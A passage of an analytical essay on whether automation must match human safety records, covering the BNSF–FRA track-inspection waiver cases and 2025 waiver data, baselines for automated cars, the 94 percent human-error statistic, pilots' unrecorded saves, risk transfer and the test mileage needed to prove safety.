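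BNSF petitioned that June to add another 4,717 miles, mostly on its northern route between Chicago and Seattle. The FRA refused in March 2022. An advisory committee of railroads, unions and other interested parties was working on a national approach to automated inspection, and the agency did not want to "short-circuit" that work by ruling on one railroad at a time.

BNSF went to the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, and reported that machines found 4.54 defects per 100 miles while inspectors found 0.01. The FRA itself had found in the first test that machines identified 200 defects for every one that inspectors did. In March 2023, Judge Smith wrote for the court that the waiver so far "appears to have been an unqualified success" and that the agency had "barely articulated any basis at all" for its refusal. The court gave the FRA 100 days to decide again.

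This ruling placed a burden of production on the FRA. Because BNSF had presented evidence, the FRA had to respond with safety reasons. The court did not decide whether those reasons could be sufficient.

The FRA refused again in June 2023. It still preferred to wait for the advisory committee, was dissatisfied with how BNSF had carried out the existing waiver, and said that BNSF "has not shown that an expanded waiver would improve railroad safety". The committee ended its work in March 2024 without agreeing on anything.

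### "Improve", "at least as safe" and "consistent with"

The court ruled against the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) a second time in June 2024. Judge Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, held that the FRA had used the wrong test. The statute lets the agency grant a waiver that is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety", but the FRA had asked for proof that safety would improve.

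The difference matters because BNSF could run its machines without a waiver. The court and the agency therefore agreed to compare automated inspections plus all the visual ones with automated inspections plus fewer visual ones. Removing a visual inspection does not by itself find more defects, so it could improve safety only indirectly, for example if fewer inspectors were hurt on the tracks, or if the railroad sent them to places where the machines had found signs of trouble. BNSF expected both benefits, but a requirement to prove an improvement would still have been very hard to meet.

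Suppose that with two visual inspections a week and no machines, 40 dangerous defects a year go unnoticed for too long on some route. Adding machines reduces the number to 15, and then dropping one of the weekly inspections raises it to 20. That is half the original number, but five more than if the railroad had used the machines and kept both inspections. Under the second comparison, which the court accepted, the waiver would fail a test that required it to improve safety or even just to maintain it. It could still be "consistent with railroad safety" if 20 is an acceptable number.

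If the number had stayed at 15 after the inspection was dropped, the waiver would have met a standard requiring it to be at least as safe, but not one requiring it to improve safety. So an applicant who must prove an improvement loses even when everyone agrees that the change is harmless.

Judge Smith did not say how much extra risk, if any, is "consistent with railroad safety." A court could read the phrase as permitting none, which would make it an equivalence test, or as permitting any risk below some tolerable level. Another statute requires the FRA to treat safety as its highest priority, which gave the agency some support for a cautious reading. But the phrase does not require a railroad to improve safety.

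Much of the railroads' evidence comes from programs that added machines and reduced visual inspections at the same time. BNSF's trial reduced the rate of geometry defects by 63 percent on the Southern Transcon, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. The railroads' trade group, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), claimed reductions of 90 percent in some cases, according to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. A fall in defects may show that the two changes together work better than the old practice, but it cannot show that they work as well as adding the machines and keeping all the visual inspections.

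The FRA did give a reason to think that inspectors add something, writing that automated inspections "cannot directly detect" problems with drainage, vegetation, crossties, switches, crossings and the bars that join lengths of rail. BNSF replied that the remaining visual inspections would deal with some of these. It also pointed out that the FRA had considered the same problems in 2021 and granted the waiver anyway. The court agreed that the agency had to explain why it now saw them differently. The FRA's earlier finding acted something like a presumption in BNSF's favor, which the agency had not rebutted.

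### What the judges disagreed about

The majority ordered the FRA to expand the waiver instead of sending the case back for a new decision, as a court normally does when it finds an agency's reasons inadequate. It read the 2021 letter as a promise that BNSF could expand the waiver if it met the conditions, and thought BNSF had met them. So the court did not have to find that fewer inspections would be safe in the new territory.

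Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but dissented from the order. In his view, the 2021 conditions were necessary for an expansion but did not guarantee one, because the FRA had a legal duty to judge each petition on its merits and could not have promised the result in advance. He also accepted the agency's argument that it could not fully evaluate BNSF's performance because BNSF had not cut its visual inspections to the level the waiver allowed.

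Graves listed unsettled questions, including the effect of the northern route's weather and terrain, and whether harm from fewer inspections might take years to appear. He would have left them to the FRA and, unlike the majority, was willing to let BNSF wait while they remained open. He wrote that another delay was "preferable to a train derailment" that a visual inspection would have prevented.

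The majority was right about the statute, but Graves had the better argument about the remedy. Success on a route to Los Angeles is some evidence about a route to Seattle, but much weaker evidence if inspectors on the first route were still doing more than the waiver required. The FRA contributed to its own defeat by basing its first refusal on the committee process instead of raising these doubts.

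Courts can also defer to the FRA when it requires larger crews. In August 2026, a divided Eleventh Circuit upheld the agency's two-person train crew rule, finding that the FRA had reasonably justified it (Chiem, 2026, *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*). The railroads lost for much the same reason that the union had lost in 2019.

### The waiver of December 2025

In April 2025, the AAR asked for a waiver that would let any of its member railroads cut visual track inspections from twice a week to twice a month while adding a monthly machine inspection. TTD, a federation of transport unions, objected in *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025) that inspectors look for 23 kinds of defect, far more than the machines can detect.

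The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on December 5, for five years. It now applied the statutory test and found the waiver "consistent with railroad safety". The AAR had also claimed that machines would find defects earlier, reduce injuries to inspectors and make railroads more efficient, but the FRA replied that it needed data to confirm each claim. The agency's administrator called the waiver an "opportunity to demonstrate" what the technology could do, according to *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* in Trains.

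The conditions let railroads meet their burden in stages. A railroad must first give the FRA thirty days' notice, name the lines it will include and hand over the previous month's inspection records. It cannot change the list of lines for a year, so it cannot drop the ones that do badly. It may then inspect by eye once a week, as long as it runs its machines over the main tracks and sidings at least once a month.

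For defects that the machines can't see, a weekly inspection is the main protection left. Suppose that inspections are *T* days apart and that an inspector has a probability *q* of noticing a given defect each time. If the defect is equally likely to appear on any day and each inspection is an independent chance to notice it, it waits on average

*T*(1/*q* − 1/2) days.

If an inspector notices a defect half the time, the average wait before it is found is 5.25 days with two evenly spaced inspections a week and 10.5 days with one. Dropping the second inspection doubles the wait whatever the chance of noticing the defect, *q*. A slowly rotting crosstie may be no more dangerous after the extra days, but a blocked drain could be if it rains. Under the AAR's original proposal, the average wait would have been more than three weeks.

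Railroads also have to keep their track in good condition to stay under the waiver. U.S. regulations sort track into classes by permitted speed, and a geometry defect counts if it would put the track in a lower class. A railroad may have no more than 2.0 such defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 that would lower the track by two or more classes. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to two visual inspections a week, starting the next inspection week, until it meets both limits again. The AAR had wanted to let railroads miss the targets for two months in a row before they had to return to two inspections, but the FRA thought this did too little about the risk of derailment.

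The automatic return is a good safeguard against worsening geometry because the inspectors come back without anyone first having to prove that the track is unsafe. But the limits cover only geometry defects, so a line with deteriorating ties and drains could stay within them. The FRA can deal with such a line only through its other powers. Railroads must report every derailment within 24 hours, for example, and the FRA can pause the waiver even for a railroad that has met every condition.

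The limits also allow very different amounts of deterioration. In April 2026, before CSX began using the waiver, its machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing, according to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) by BMWED, the track workers' union that brought the 2019 case. That is about 0.22 defects per 100 miles, so the rate could rise almost ninefold before CSX had to restore the second weekly inspection. Each railroad must report annually on how its track's condition compares with that before the waiver. This could reveal such a decline, but a decline alone does not trigger the automatic return.

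Railroads can choose how to group their lines when they calculate the rates. CSX put all 4,516 miles of its waiver track into one group. One complete test of that group could find 90 geometry defects without exceeding the limit, even if all of them were on the same stretch of line. A large group is also risky for the railroad because exceeding the limit brings back the second inspection throughout the group.

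Railroads must report their defects, missed inspections and derailments every month, and the FRA publishes the reports with its own analysis. Railroads must also state how far they have reduced visual inspections, because results gathered while inspectors keep to the old schedule cannot show that the schedule is unnecessary. After the first year, the FRA will consider whether to allow even fewer inspections. A railroad that wants credit for the benefits the AAR claimed must propose a way to measure them, which CSX chose not to do.

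The waiver therefore divides the burden of proof between the railroads and the union. If the data are inconclusive after a year, the railroads should fail to get the further reductions they asked for. But they can normally keep inspecting once a week until the waiver expires in December 2030, as long as they meet the conditions.

### The first results

Union Pacific started using the waiver on March 29, 2026. BNSF, which was still operating under an extension of its older waiver in February, followed on part of its network on April 5. In July, CSX started using the waiver and BNSF began using it on the rest of its network. Norfolk Southern followed in August. According to BMWED, the waiver covered nearly a third of the largest railroads' track from July.

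The two sides' figures seem impossible to reconcile. According to Progressive Railroading, the AAR says machines have identified up to 200 times more defects than visual inspections. BMWED replied in *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) that inspectors found about 3,573 defects and machines about 454 in the first month of the waiver. The union's own figures vary, since its website gives first-month totals for BNSF's southern territory and Union Pacific that add up to about 3,170 defects found by inspectors and 247 by machines.

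Most of the disagreement disappears once the defects are sorted by kind. BMWED has also published counts from the data that each railroad submitted before it began using the waiver:

| Railroad | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Other defects found by inspectors | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 156 | 6,986 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 16 | 629 | 35 |
| CSX | 0 | 252 | 60 |

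Machines found more geometry defects than inspectors on all three railroads, but inspectors found hundreds or thousands of defects of other kinds. The machines' advantage in geometry was less than five to one at BNSF and about two to one at Union Pacific, far below 200 to one. At BNSF, inspectors also found more of the worst geometry defects, those serious enough to lower the track by two or more classes. They found at least 42, and machines found 10. Inspectors pass over the track much more often, which may partly explain these results. CSX also said its staff could not find a third of the machine-reported defects when they checked.

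BMWED often says that machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects and that the other 74 percent need a human. Elsewhere on the same page, it says that 74 percent of the defects *identified by human inspectors* are of kinds that machines aren't designed to detect. These claims differ because inspectors miss many geometry defects, so a count based on what they find will understate the share that machines could have found.

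To decide whether a second weekly inspection is worth keeping, one would need to know how many dangerous defects it catches that would otherwise cause harm before the next inspection. Neither side's totals show this. Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) rightly points out that some defects matter more than others. It reports that 96 percent of the defects inspectors found on the railroad's waiver routes could wait for routine maintenance, so the dispute is about the remaining 4 percent.

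Union Pacific also reported in September that track had caused no derailments on its waiver routes since the waiver began. BMWED had reported three derailments on those routes in little more than a month, without giving their causes. Both statements can be true, since a broken wheel or a crew's mistake can also derail a train. Derailments caused by track are so rare that a few months without one on about 2,200 miles of track is weak evidence of safety.

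It is also unclear how far Union Pacific has reduced its inspections. BMWED says it has confirmation that the company cut them to once a week. Union Pacific says it inspects more than the waiver requires, and that its coverage rose from 17,000 track miles in March to 29,000 in June. If all the June miles were visual inspections on its waiver routes, people inspected that track about three times a week that month, more often than the ordinary rule requires. A good record under those conditions would not be evidence that the second weekly inspection is unnecessary.

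Near Altoona, Pennsylvania, four trains derailed in 2026 on a Norfolk Southern line that came under the waiver on August 2. Two of the derailments happened after that date, but Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports the company's statement that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. WPSU's *See video* (2026) attributes one of the two earlier derailments to a mechanical fault and the other to a problem with the track. If Norfolk Southern's account is correct, neither the derailments near Altoona nor any months without one are evidence for or against the waiver.

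The union's strongest complaints are about what the railroads have handed over. In the first month, it says, BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested by machine and Union Pacific more than 100. Three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the waiver's limit for the most serious geometry defects, which should have brought back the second weekly inspection. The union also says that BNSF and Union Pacific supplied summaries and lists of defects instead of the full measurements. The FRA had asked for "inspection records", which may or may not include every measurement, but outsiders cannot check a machine's performance from a list of the defects it reported. These are failures to meet a burden of production, and the FRA could fix them without deciding whether the waiver is safe.

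The railroads can fairly reply that human inspection fails too. Three people died when a passenger train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in 2021. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a BNSF inspector had probably missed defects in the track because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Machines might have found some of those defects, and an inspector with fewer routine trips might have had time to find the rest. But none of the waiver's conditions requires a railroad to give inspectors more time, so a railroad could use the savings to employ fewer inspectors instead.

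### A stricter test in Congress

The union wants Congress to take the decision away from the FRA. The *Secure Tracks Act*, introduced in both chambers, would require visual inspection at least twice a week on main lines in the faster track classes. Whenever the evidence was inconclusive, the present schedule would stand, and the railroads would have to persuade Congress to change the law. The AAR calls the bill bad for safety and says technologies such as automated inspection helped bring the rate of track-caused accidents to a record low in 2025. Most railroads kept to the full schedule of visual inspections that year, so the low rate is at least as consistent with keeping that schedule, as the union wants.

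In May 2026, Representative Dina Titus proposed going further. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (2026) would forbid a waiver of any federal rail safety regulation if the alternative method of inspection "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that the FRA treats as unsafe. Geometry machines could never meet this standard, because they don't check drains or switches. Judging by CSX's results, human inspectors wouldn't meet it either. They found no geometry defects in 56,989 miles of inspections, while the machines found 60 in less than half that distance. Because the amendment would test the alternative method by itself, it would rule out even a combination of machines and weekly inspections that the railroads had proved safer than two inspections a week.

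## What exactly is the safety record that automation has to match?

A regulator can more fairly ask a machine's proponent to match the baseline than demand that the machine find every defect. The baseline is the human-run system, with its accident rate and operating conditions, and nobody can simply look it up. Hancock (2018) wrote that most comparisons between human drivers and automated vehicles had been "at best uneven, and at worst, unfair". One reason is that whoever makes the comparison can choose which people and which accidents to count.

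### Which people, in which conditions?

The U.S. average is one road death per 74 million miles, while Koopman and Widen cite one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. Automated cars with one death per 120 million miles would have 38 percent fewer deaths per mile than American drivers and 60 percent more than British drivers.

Roads within a single state can differ even more. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the Turnpike, the safest. Suppose people drive half their miles on each type, and that for every given distance they have one death on the safe roads and five on the dangerous ones, for an average of three. A company that runs its automated cars only on the safe roads, and has two deaths over the same distance, can announce that its cars are a third safer than the average driver, even though they are twice as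 dangerous as people on those roads.

An analyst can correct for this by working out what would happen if people drove where the automated cars drive. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of the automated fleet's miles that fall under condition *i*, such as rural highways at night, and let *h*ᵢ be the human death rate under that condition. The baseline is then

*h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ.

In the example, all the automated miles are on safe roads, so the baseline is one death rather than three. Koopman and Widen think this calculation can be done but is much harder than citing a national average, because it needs a human death rate for every combination of road, weather, vehicle and driver.

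The choice of which drivers to compare with can also reverse the result. Suppose drunk drivers account for 2 percent of miles and 30 percent of deaths. Sober drivers then account for 98 percent of miles and 70 percent of deaths, so their death rate is about 29 percent below average. A car with a death rate 20 percent below average would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober driver.

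The right baseline depends on whom the car replaces. If it carries home people who would otherwise have driven drunk, the baseline should include the crashes they would have had. If it replaces sober taxi drivers, it has to match their record. Legislators may also exclude drunk drivers from the baseline on principle, as Britain did with its "careful and competent" driver standard.

Highly trained operators who follow set procedures are easier to describe. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, contrast the staff of nuclear power plants with car drivers, whose behavior varies with age, experience and country. Airline pilots are more like the plant staff, but their safety record also reflects the autopilots and collision warnings they already fly with. A proponent of removing a pilot has to match what the pilots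 and this equipment achieve together.

The same problem arises when an automated car has better equipment than the cars people drive. Suppose automatic emergency braking cuts deaths by 20 percent, and letting the computer drive raises them by 11 percent. The automated car would have about 89 percent as many deaths (0.8 × 1.11) as an ordinary car without the braking system. It would look 11 percent safer, even though the same car would be safer still with a person driving.

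Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, and they cite some evidence for it. In a 2023 analysis by Goodall, early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated crash rate 11 percent higher with the feature on than with it off, but still much lower than the rate for American cars in general. If the question is whether to replace the driver, the fair comparison is with a person driving the same car. The court and the railroad regulator chose the equivalent baseline when they compared reduced track inspections with using the machines and keeping all the inspectors.

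### Which harms and which years?

Companies sometimes count only the crashes for which their vehicle was to blame. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that brake so unexpectedly that other cars rear-end them twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars. The driver behind always gets the blame, so the fleet's at-fault record is perfect. Koopman and Widen would require automated cars to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes. The requirement would also give the cars credit for defensive driving, such as waiting for a speeding car to pass before turning.

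The result can also depend on whether one counts deaths per mile or deaths per person. If automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths per mile, but cheap rides lead people to travel 20 percent farther, total deaths rise by 8 percent. Koopman prefers to count harm per person, partly because robotaxis may draw passengers from buses and trains, which are safer than cars. A proponent can answer that the extra trips are worth something to the people who take them, which may justify some added risk but doesn't show that the cars save lives.

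When accidents are rare, the measured accident rate depends heavily on which years are counted. The transport authority with a hundred desks has an accident about every eleven years. If its baseline is the last ten years and they included no accident, only perfect software could match the record. If it goes back two more years and finds an accident, software that has one accident in twelve years would match it. A longer period gives a steadier rate, but it also includes older equipment and perhaps lighter traffic.

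The human record may also improve after the authority has set its baseline. If human drivers' death rate fell by 3 percent a year as safer cars replaced old ones, an automated car that started out 20 percent safer and never improved would fall behind them after a little more than seven years, yet it would still be 20 percent safer than the original baseline. Developers can fairly reply that their software will improve too. A fixed baseline is good enough for deciding whether to approve a system, but an authority deciding whether to keep it should compare it with the best human-run system available at that time. If a control room were fully automated, the authority could only estimate how well people would have done, because there would be no current human record.

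### What the 94 percent figure measured

Proponents of automation often base their case on how many accidents people cause. In January 2022, the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) still stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". According to Vice, the agency cited this figure as the reason automated vehicles could save lives. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* describes how people extend the argument to claim that cars would be almost 20 times safer if automation left only the other 6 percent of crashes.

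The 94 percent figure comes from a survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. In NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), the statistician Santokh Singh analyzed 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. Investigators went to the scene and normally chose one "critical reason" for the event that led to the first impact, which was often the last failure in a chain of events. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, give or take 2.2 percentage points, and to the vehicle and the environment in about 2 percent each. The critical reasons for the rest were unknown. Singh warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

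Suppose a driver with worn tires enters a badly marked bend too fast and leaves the road. An investigator who has to pick one reason will probably pick the speed, even if a better sign or new tires would also have prevented the crash. The investigators chose road design as the reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. According to Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), critics object that the 94 percent figure ignores roads whose design suggests to drivers that speeding is acceptable. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, called NHTSA's continued use of the figure "dangerous" in an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado.

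The sample was also limited to crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing (Mueller, 2022, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*). It therefore probably missed many drunk or sleepy drivers, whom automation might help most.

Even if drivers did cause 94 percent of crashes, automation would prevent them all only if it made none of the same mistakes. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted crashes from the same survey by driver error. They assumed that automated cars would perceive hazards better than people and would never be drunk or asleep. Only 33 percent of crashes involved just perception failures (23 percent) or incapacitated drivers (10 percent). The other 67 percent could remain if designers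 let the cars speed, misjudge other drivers or choose bad evasive maneuvers as people do.

An industry consortium, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, replied that automated cars could also avoid crashes that result from speeding and breaking traffic laws. It put the avoidable share at 72 percent with those crashes included, according to Fudzilla. The difference between 33 and 72 percent therefore depends largely on whether designers make the car obey the speed limit when its passengers are in a hurry. Mueller and colleagues had similarly written that designers would have to put safety ahead of passengers' preferences.

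None of these percentages accounts for crashes that a human driver would avoid but a machine would not. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, pointed out that people can also be "amazing drivers" and that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer.

### The accidents that people prevent

A save is an event that a human operator kept from becoming an accident. Accident statistics omit saves, so they show the harm people's mistakes cause but not the harm their good decisions prevent.

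Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues raised this problem in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), written for NASA. Analysts cite human error as a factor in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents, and some proponents of automation use that figure to argue for removing pilots. Uber, for example, called pilot error a leading cause of deaths and concluded that its planned air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible. But Holbrook and colleagues also cite a working group on cockpit automation, which found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights. They usually do so without difficulty.

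In a later presentation, *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management*, Holbrook (2024) estimated that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. The percentages above would produce this ratio if there were one accident for about every 630,000 flights, because dividing 126,000 interventions (20 percent of those flights) by 0.8 accidents (80 percent of one) gives 157,500. If Holbrook calculated it this way, the ratio counts every malfunction that a crew handled as an intervention. Many of these malfunctions, such as the failure of a part with a working backup, might not have led to an accident even if the crew had responded badly, so the number of accidents that pilots prevented could be much smaller.

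In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer with expert knowledge of flying watches an airline crew from the cockpit during a normal flight. The observer records threats, such as bad weather, along with the crew's errors and how the crew recovered from them. Threats and errors go into standard categories, but the observer describes what the crew did well in an unstructured written account. An airline can therefore easily count how often crews used the wrong procedure, but not how often they kept a flight out of trouble. Observers may also miss actions that crews take before any threat appears. Air traffic services in Britain and Ireland have a survey that records controllers' good practices, but it covers only five areas, such as visual scanning and active listening.

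Holbrook and colleagues interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers, who said they didn't normally report their adjustments to routine disturbances because they saw them as part of the job. The researchers also looked for such adjustments in flight recordings. In one case, a crew slowed its descent early and avoided going too fast at 1,000 feet. Nobody can tell from the recording alone whether this prevented an accident, or even why the crew did it.

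A study by Stewart and colleagues of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports found that only 12.4 percent stayed within 300 feet of the altitudes and one mile of the path in the published arrival procedure. Software that always followed the procedure would fly differently from nearly nine crews in ten. Some of those crews may have been avoiding storms, but the researchers did not know the reasons, so the study doesn't show how many of the deviations made flights safer.

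The evidence for dramatic saves is clearer. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), written for the Federal Aviation Administration, analyzes 14 accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome, including a United Airlines flight with a badly damaged engine. These cases show that pilots can solve problems for which they have no checklist, but not how often they succeed, because Sarter and colleagues chose cases with good outcomes. They concluded that they still needed data on what crews do every day.

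ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the magazine of an airline pilots' union, likewise calls pilots' role in routine safety "largely unstudied". The union has an obvious interest in what such studies find, but it is also helping to collect the data through pilot groups that work with NASA. Another NASA project, which Matthews (2025) describes in *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, uses language models to search pilots' written reports for protective actions. The reporting system receives almost 2,000 new reports a week, too many for people to analyze easily. But pilots write these reports after an event, so the search will miss problems they prevented before they saw anything to report.

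Opponents of automation should count only the human corrections that would still be needed if the people were gone. If one pilot enters the wrong altitude and the other notices, the second pilot has prevented an accident that might never have threatened an aircraft without pilots.

### Adding up the gains and losses

The effect of automation on the number of accidents is:

new accidents = old accidents − human-caused accidents removed + saves lost + accidents of new kinds.

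Suppose an industry has ten accidents a year, seven of them human-caused, and its operators make 2,000 saves. A proponent who looks only at the accident reports will expect automation to reduce the total from ten to three. But the machine must also handle the 2,000 events that people now keep from becoming accidents. If we assume that it removes all seven human-caused accidents and causes none of a new kind, the results are:

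| Saved events the machine handles | Saves lost | New total of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 10 | 13 |
| 99.65% | 7 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 5 |

A machine that handles 99.5 percent of these events would increase accidents by almost a third, while one that handles 99.9 percent would halve them. In a trial with a hundred such events, both machines would probably handle every one.

More generally, let *H* be the human-caused accidents removed, *N* the accidents of new kinds and *S* the saves. The machine breaks even when it handles a share of the saved events equal to

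1 − (*H* − *N*)/*S*.

This share depends heavily on the number of saves, which nobody has measured well. With 200 saves a year, the machine would break even by handling 96.5 percent of them, but with 20,000 it would have to handle 99.965 percent. If we treated all of Holbrook's 157,000 interventions per pilot-error accident as saves, the required share would be about 99.9994 percent. If only one intervention in a hundred prevented an accident, it would be about 99.94 percent. An opponent of automation who relies on saves therefore has to give some evidence of how many there are. A proponent who cites only human-caused accidents has left out a number that could reverse the result.

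The formula also leaves little room for accidents of new kinds. Two such accidents a year would raise the break-even share from 99.65 to 99.75 percent. With more than seven, the machine would increase total accidents even if it handled every saved event.

Robotaxis have shown what such accidents might look like. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen describe one that hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. Another robotaxi followed a bus with a joint in the middle, tracked only the front half and drove into the back half. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work.

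Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all these types of mistakes too, so not every strange crash belongs in the last term of the formula. The danger of a whole fleet failing at once is more distinctive to automation. A faulty update or a power outage that darkens the traffic signals could cause many crashes in a day, after years in which the fleet's record looked excellent.

### When a lower total is not enough

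Many people in the car industry use a standard called positive risk balance, which requires an automated car to be no more dangerous overall than a human driver. A German ethics commission helped establish it in 2017. Koopman and Widen want a stricter standard, because a lower total risk can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others.

In an example from Goodall, automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall but puts pedestrians, who may never ride in such a car, in more danger. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. Risk could shift in a similar way on the railways if fewer track inspections led to fewer injuries among inspectors but more derailments.

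Koopman and Widen also object to using lives saved to excuse negligent driving. If a computer runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, they want the law to treat it as it would treat a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. A person who has saved a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Their argument is a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible for that death, but not necessarily to take the whole fleet off the road. Regulators can often require a repair instead. One manufacturer had programmed its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and a recall corrected that behavior without banning the cars.

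The main objection to these extra conditions is that they can lead to more deaths overall. If a regulator rejected the cars in Goodall's example to protect the 100 pedestrians, 1,000 car occupants would die instead. Koopman and Widen concede that limiting risk transfer arguably reduces the technology's potential benefit, and Koopman accepts that meeting all the conditions may at first mean saving "not-quite-as-many lives".

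The seriousness of this objection depends on whether the developer can fix the problem. Suppose Goodall's figures are annual and better pedestrian detection would take three months to develop. Keeping the cars off the road until then would result in about 225 more deaths overall, so the regulator might do better to let them operate only where there are few pedestrians while the developer works on the fix. If no fix or restriction is possible, the regulator has to decide whether protecting the pedestrians is worth the other deaths. Koopman and Widen give good reasons to count harm to bystanders separately, but those reasons do not show that no number of lives saved could outweigh it.

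A rule against any increase in risk for any group would also be almost impossible to satisfy. If a regulator divided road users into fifty groups, at least one would probably have a worse year by chance, even if the cars were safer for everyone. Koopman's requirement is easier to meet because it forbids only substantial increases. To apply it fairly, though, the regulator would have to name the groups and define a substantial increase before seeing the results.

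## How much accident-free operation shows that automation is as safe?

The simplest way to compare an automated system with the people it would replace is to run it and wait for accidents. If it runs long enough without one, its proponent can argue that a more dangerous system would probably have had one. If those people rarely have accidents, this can take decades or centuries.

### The rule of three

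Suppose accidents happen independently and at a constant rate λ. The chance of having none over an exposure *T*, measured in hours or miles, is e^(−λ*T*). A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that a system's accident rate is below λ needs a run so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without an accident:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

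The run must therefore last about three times the average interval between accidents. If one accident happens along the way, the tester has to use the chance of having at most one, (1 + λ*T*)e^(−λ*T*), which does not fall to 5 percent until *T* is about 4.7/λ. Each further accident lengthens the test again:

| Accidents during the test | Exposure needed | Control room (one accident per 10 million hours) | Roads (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) | Airliner system (one failure per billion hours) |
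|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/λ | 30 million hours | 275 million miles | 3.0 billion hours |
| 1 | 4.7/λ | 47 million hours | 435 million miles | 4.7 billion hours |
| 2 | 6.3/λ | 63 million hours | 578 million miles | 6.3 billion hours |

The 275-million-mile figure became well known in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock compared automated cars with the 2013 American traffic death rate in *Driving to Safety*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The transport authority would have to run all hundred of its desks for 34 years without an accident. A thousand airliners flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years.

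The airliner requirement is less strict than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at the required rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many systems that could fail.

Ninety-five percent confidence means that a system with an accident rate above λ would have had at most a 5 percent chance of doing so well, not that there is a 95 percent probability that the system is safe. Even software exactly as safe as the controllers would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30 million hours without an accident. To have an 80 percent chance, it would have to be about 13 times as safe as they are. An opponent who insists on an accident-free run of this length is therefore asking for software much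 safer than the controllers.

### Proving an improvement

A longer test can allow for some accidents and still show that a system is safer than people. Let *h* be the human death rate and *A* the fraction by which the automated cars reduce it. To have an 80 percent chance of proving the improvement with 95 percent confidence, the cars must drive about

*n* = 6.2(1 − *A*)/(*A*²*h*) miles.

With a 20 percent reduction, this comes to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars. With a 5 percent reduction, it comes to 215 billion miles. Because *A* is squared, a proponent needs far more miles to prove a modest improvement than a large one. For more common events, the distances are manageable. Proving a 20 percent reduction would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

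Kalra and Paddock made the task easier by treating the human death rate as exactly known. That is reasonable for American roads, because they have tens of thousands of deaths a year, but not for the control room. If the authority's hundred desks had four accidents in fifty years, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 40 million hours to one per 4 million. The supplier would have to match an accident rate that the authority knew only to within a factor of about ten.

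Jones (2025), a software engineer, objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to another of the 2016 figures, the 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with a hundred cars, needed to measure a death rate to within 20 percent. Jones asked why anyone would test only a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year could cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not prove safety *before* release, and a developer with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released them. The public would therefore bear the risk while the developer was still gathering the proof.

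### More copies, fewer bugs and backup versions

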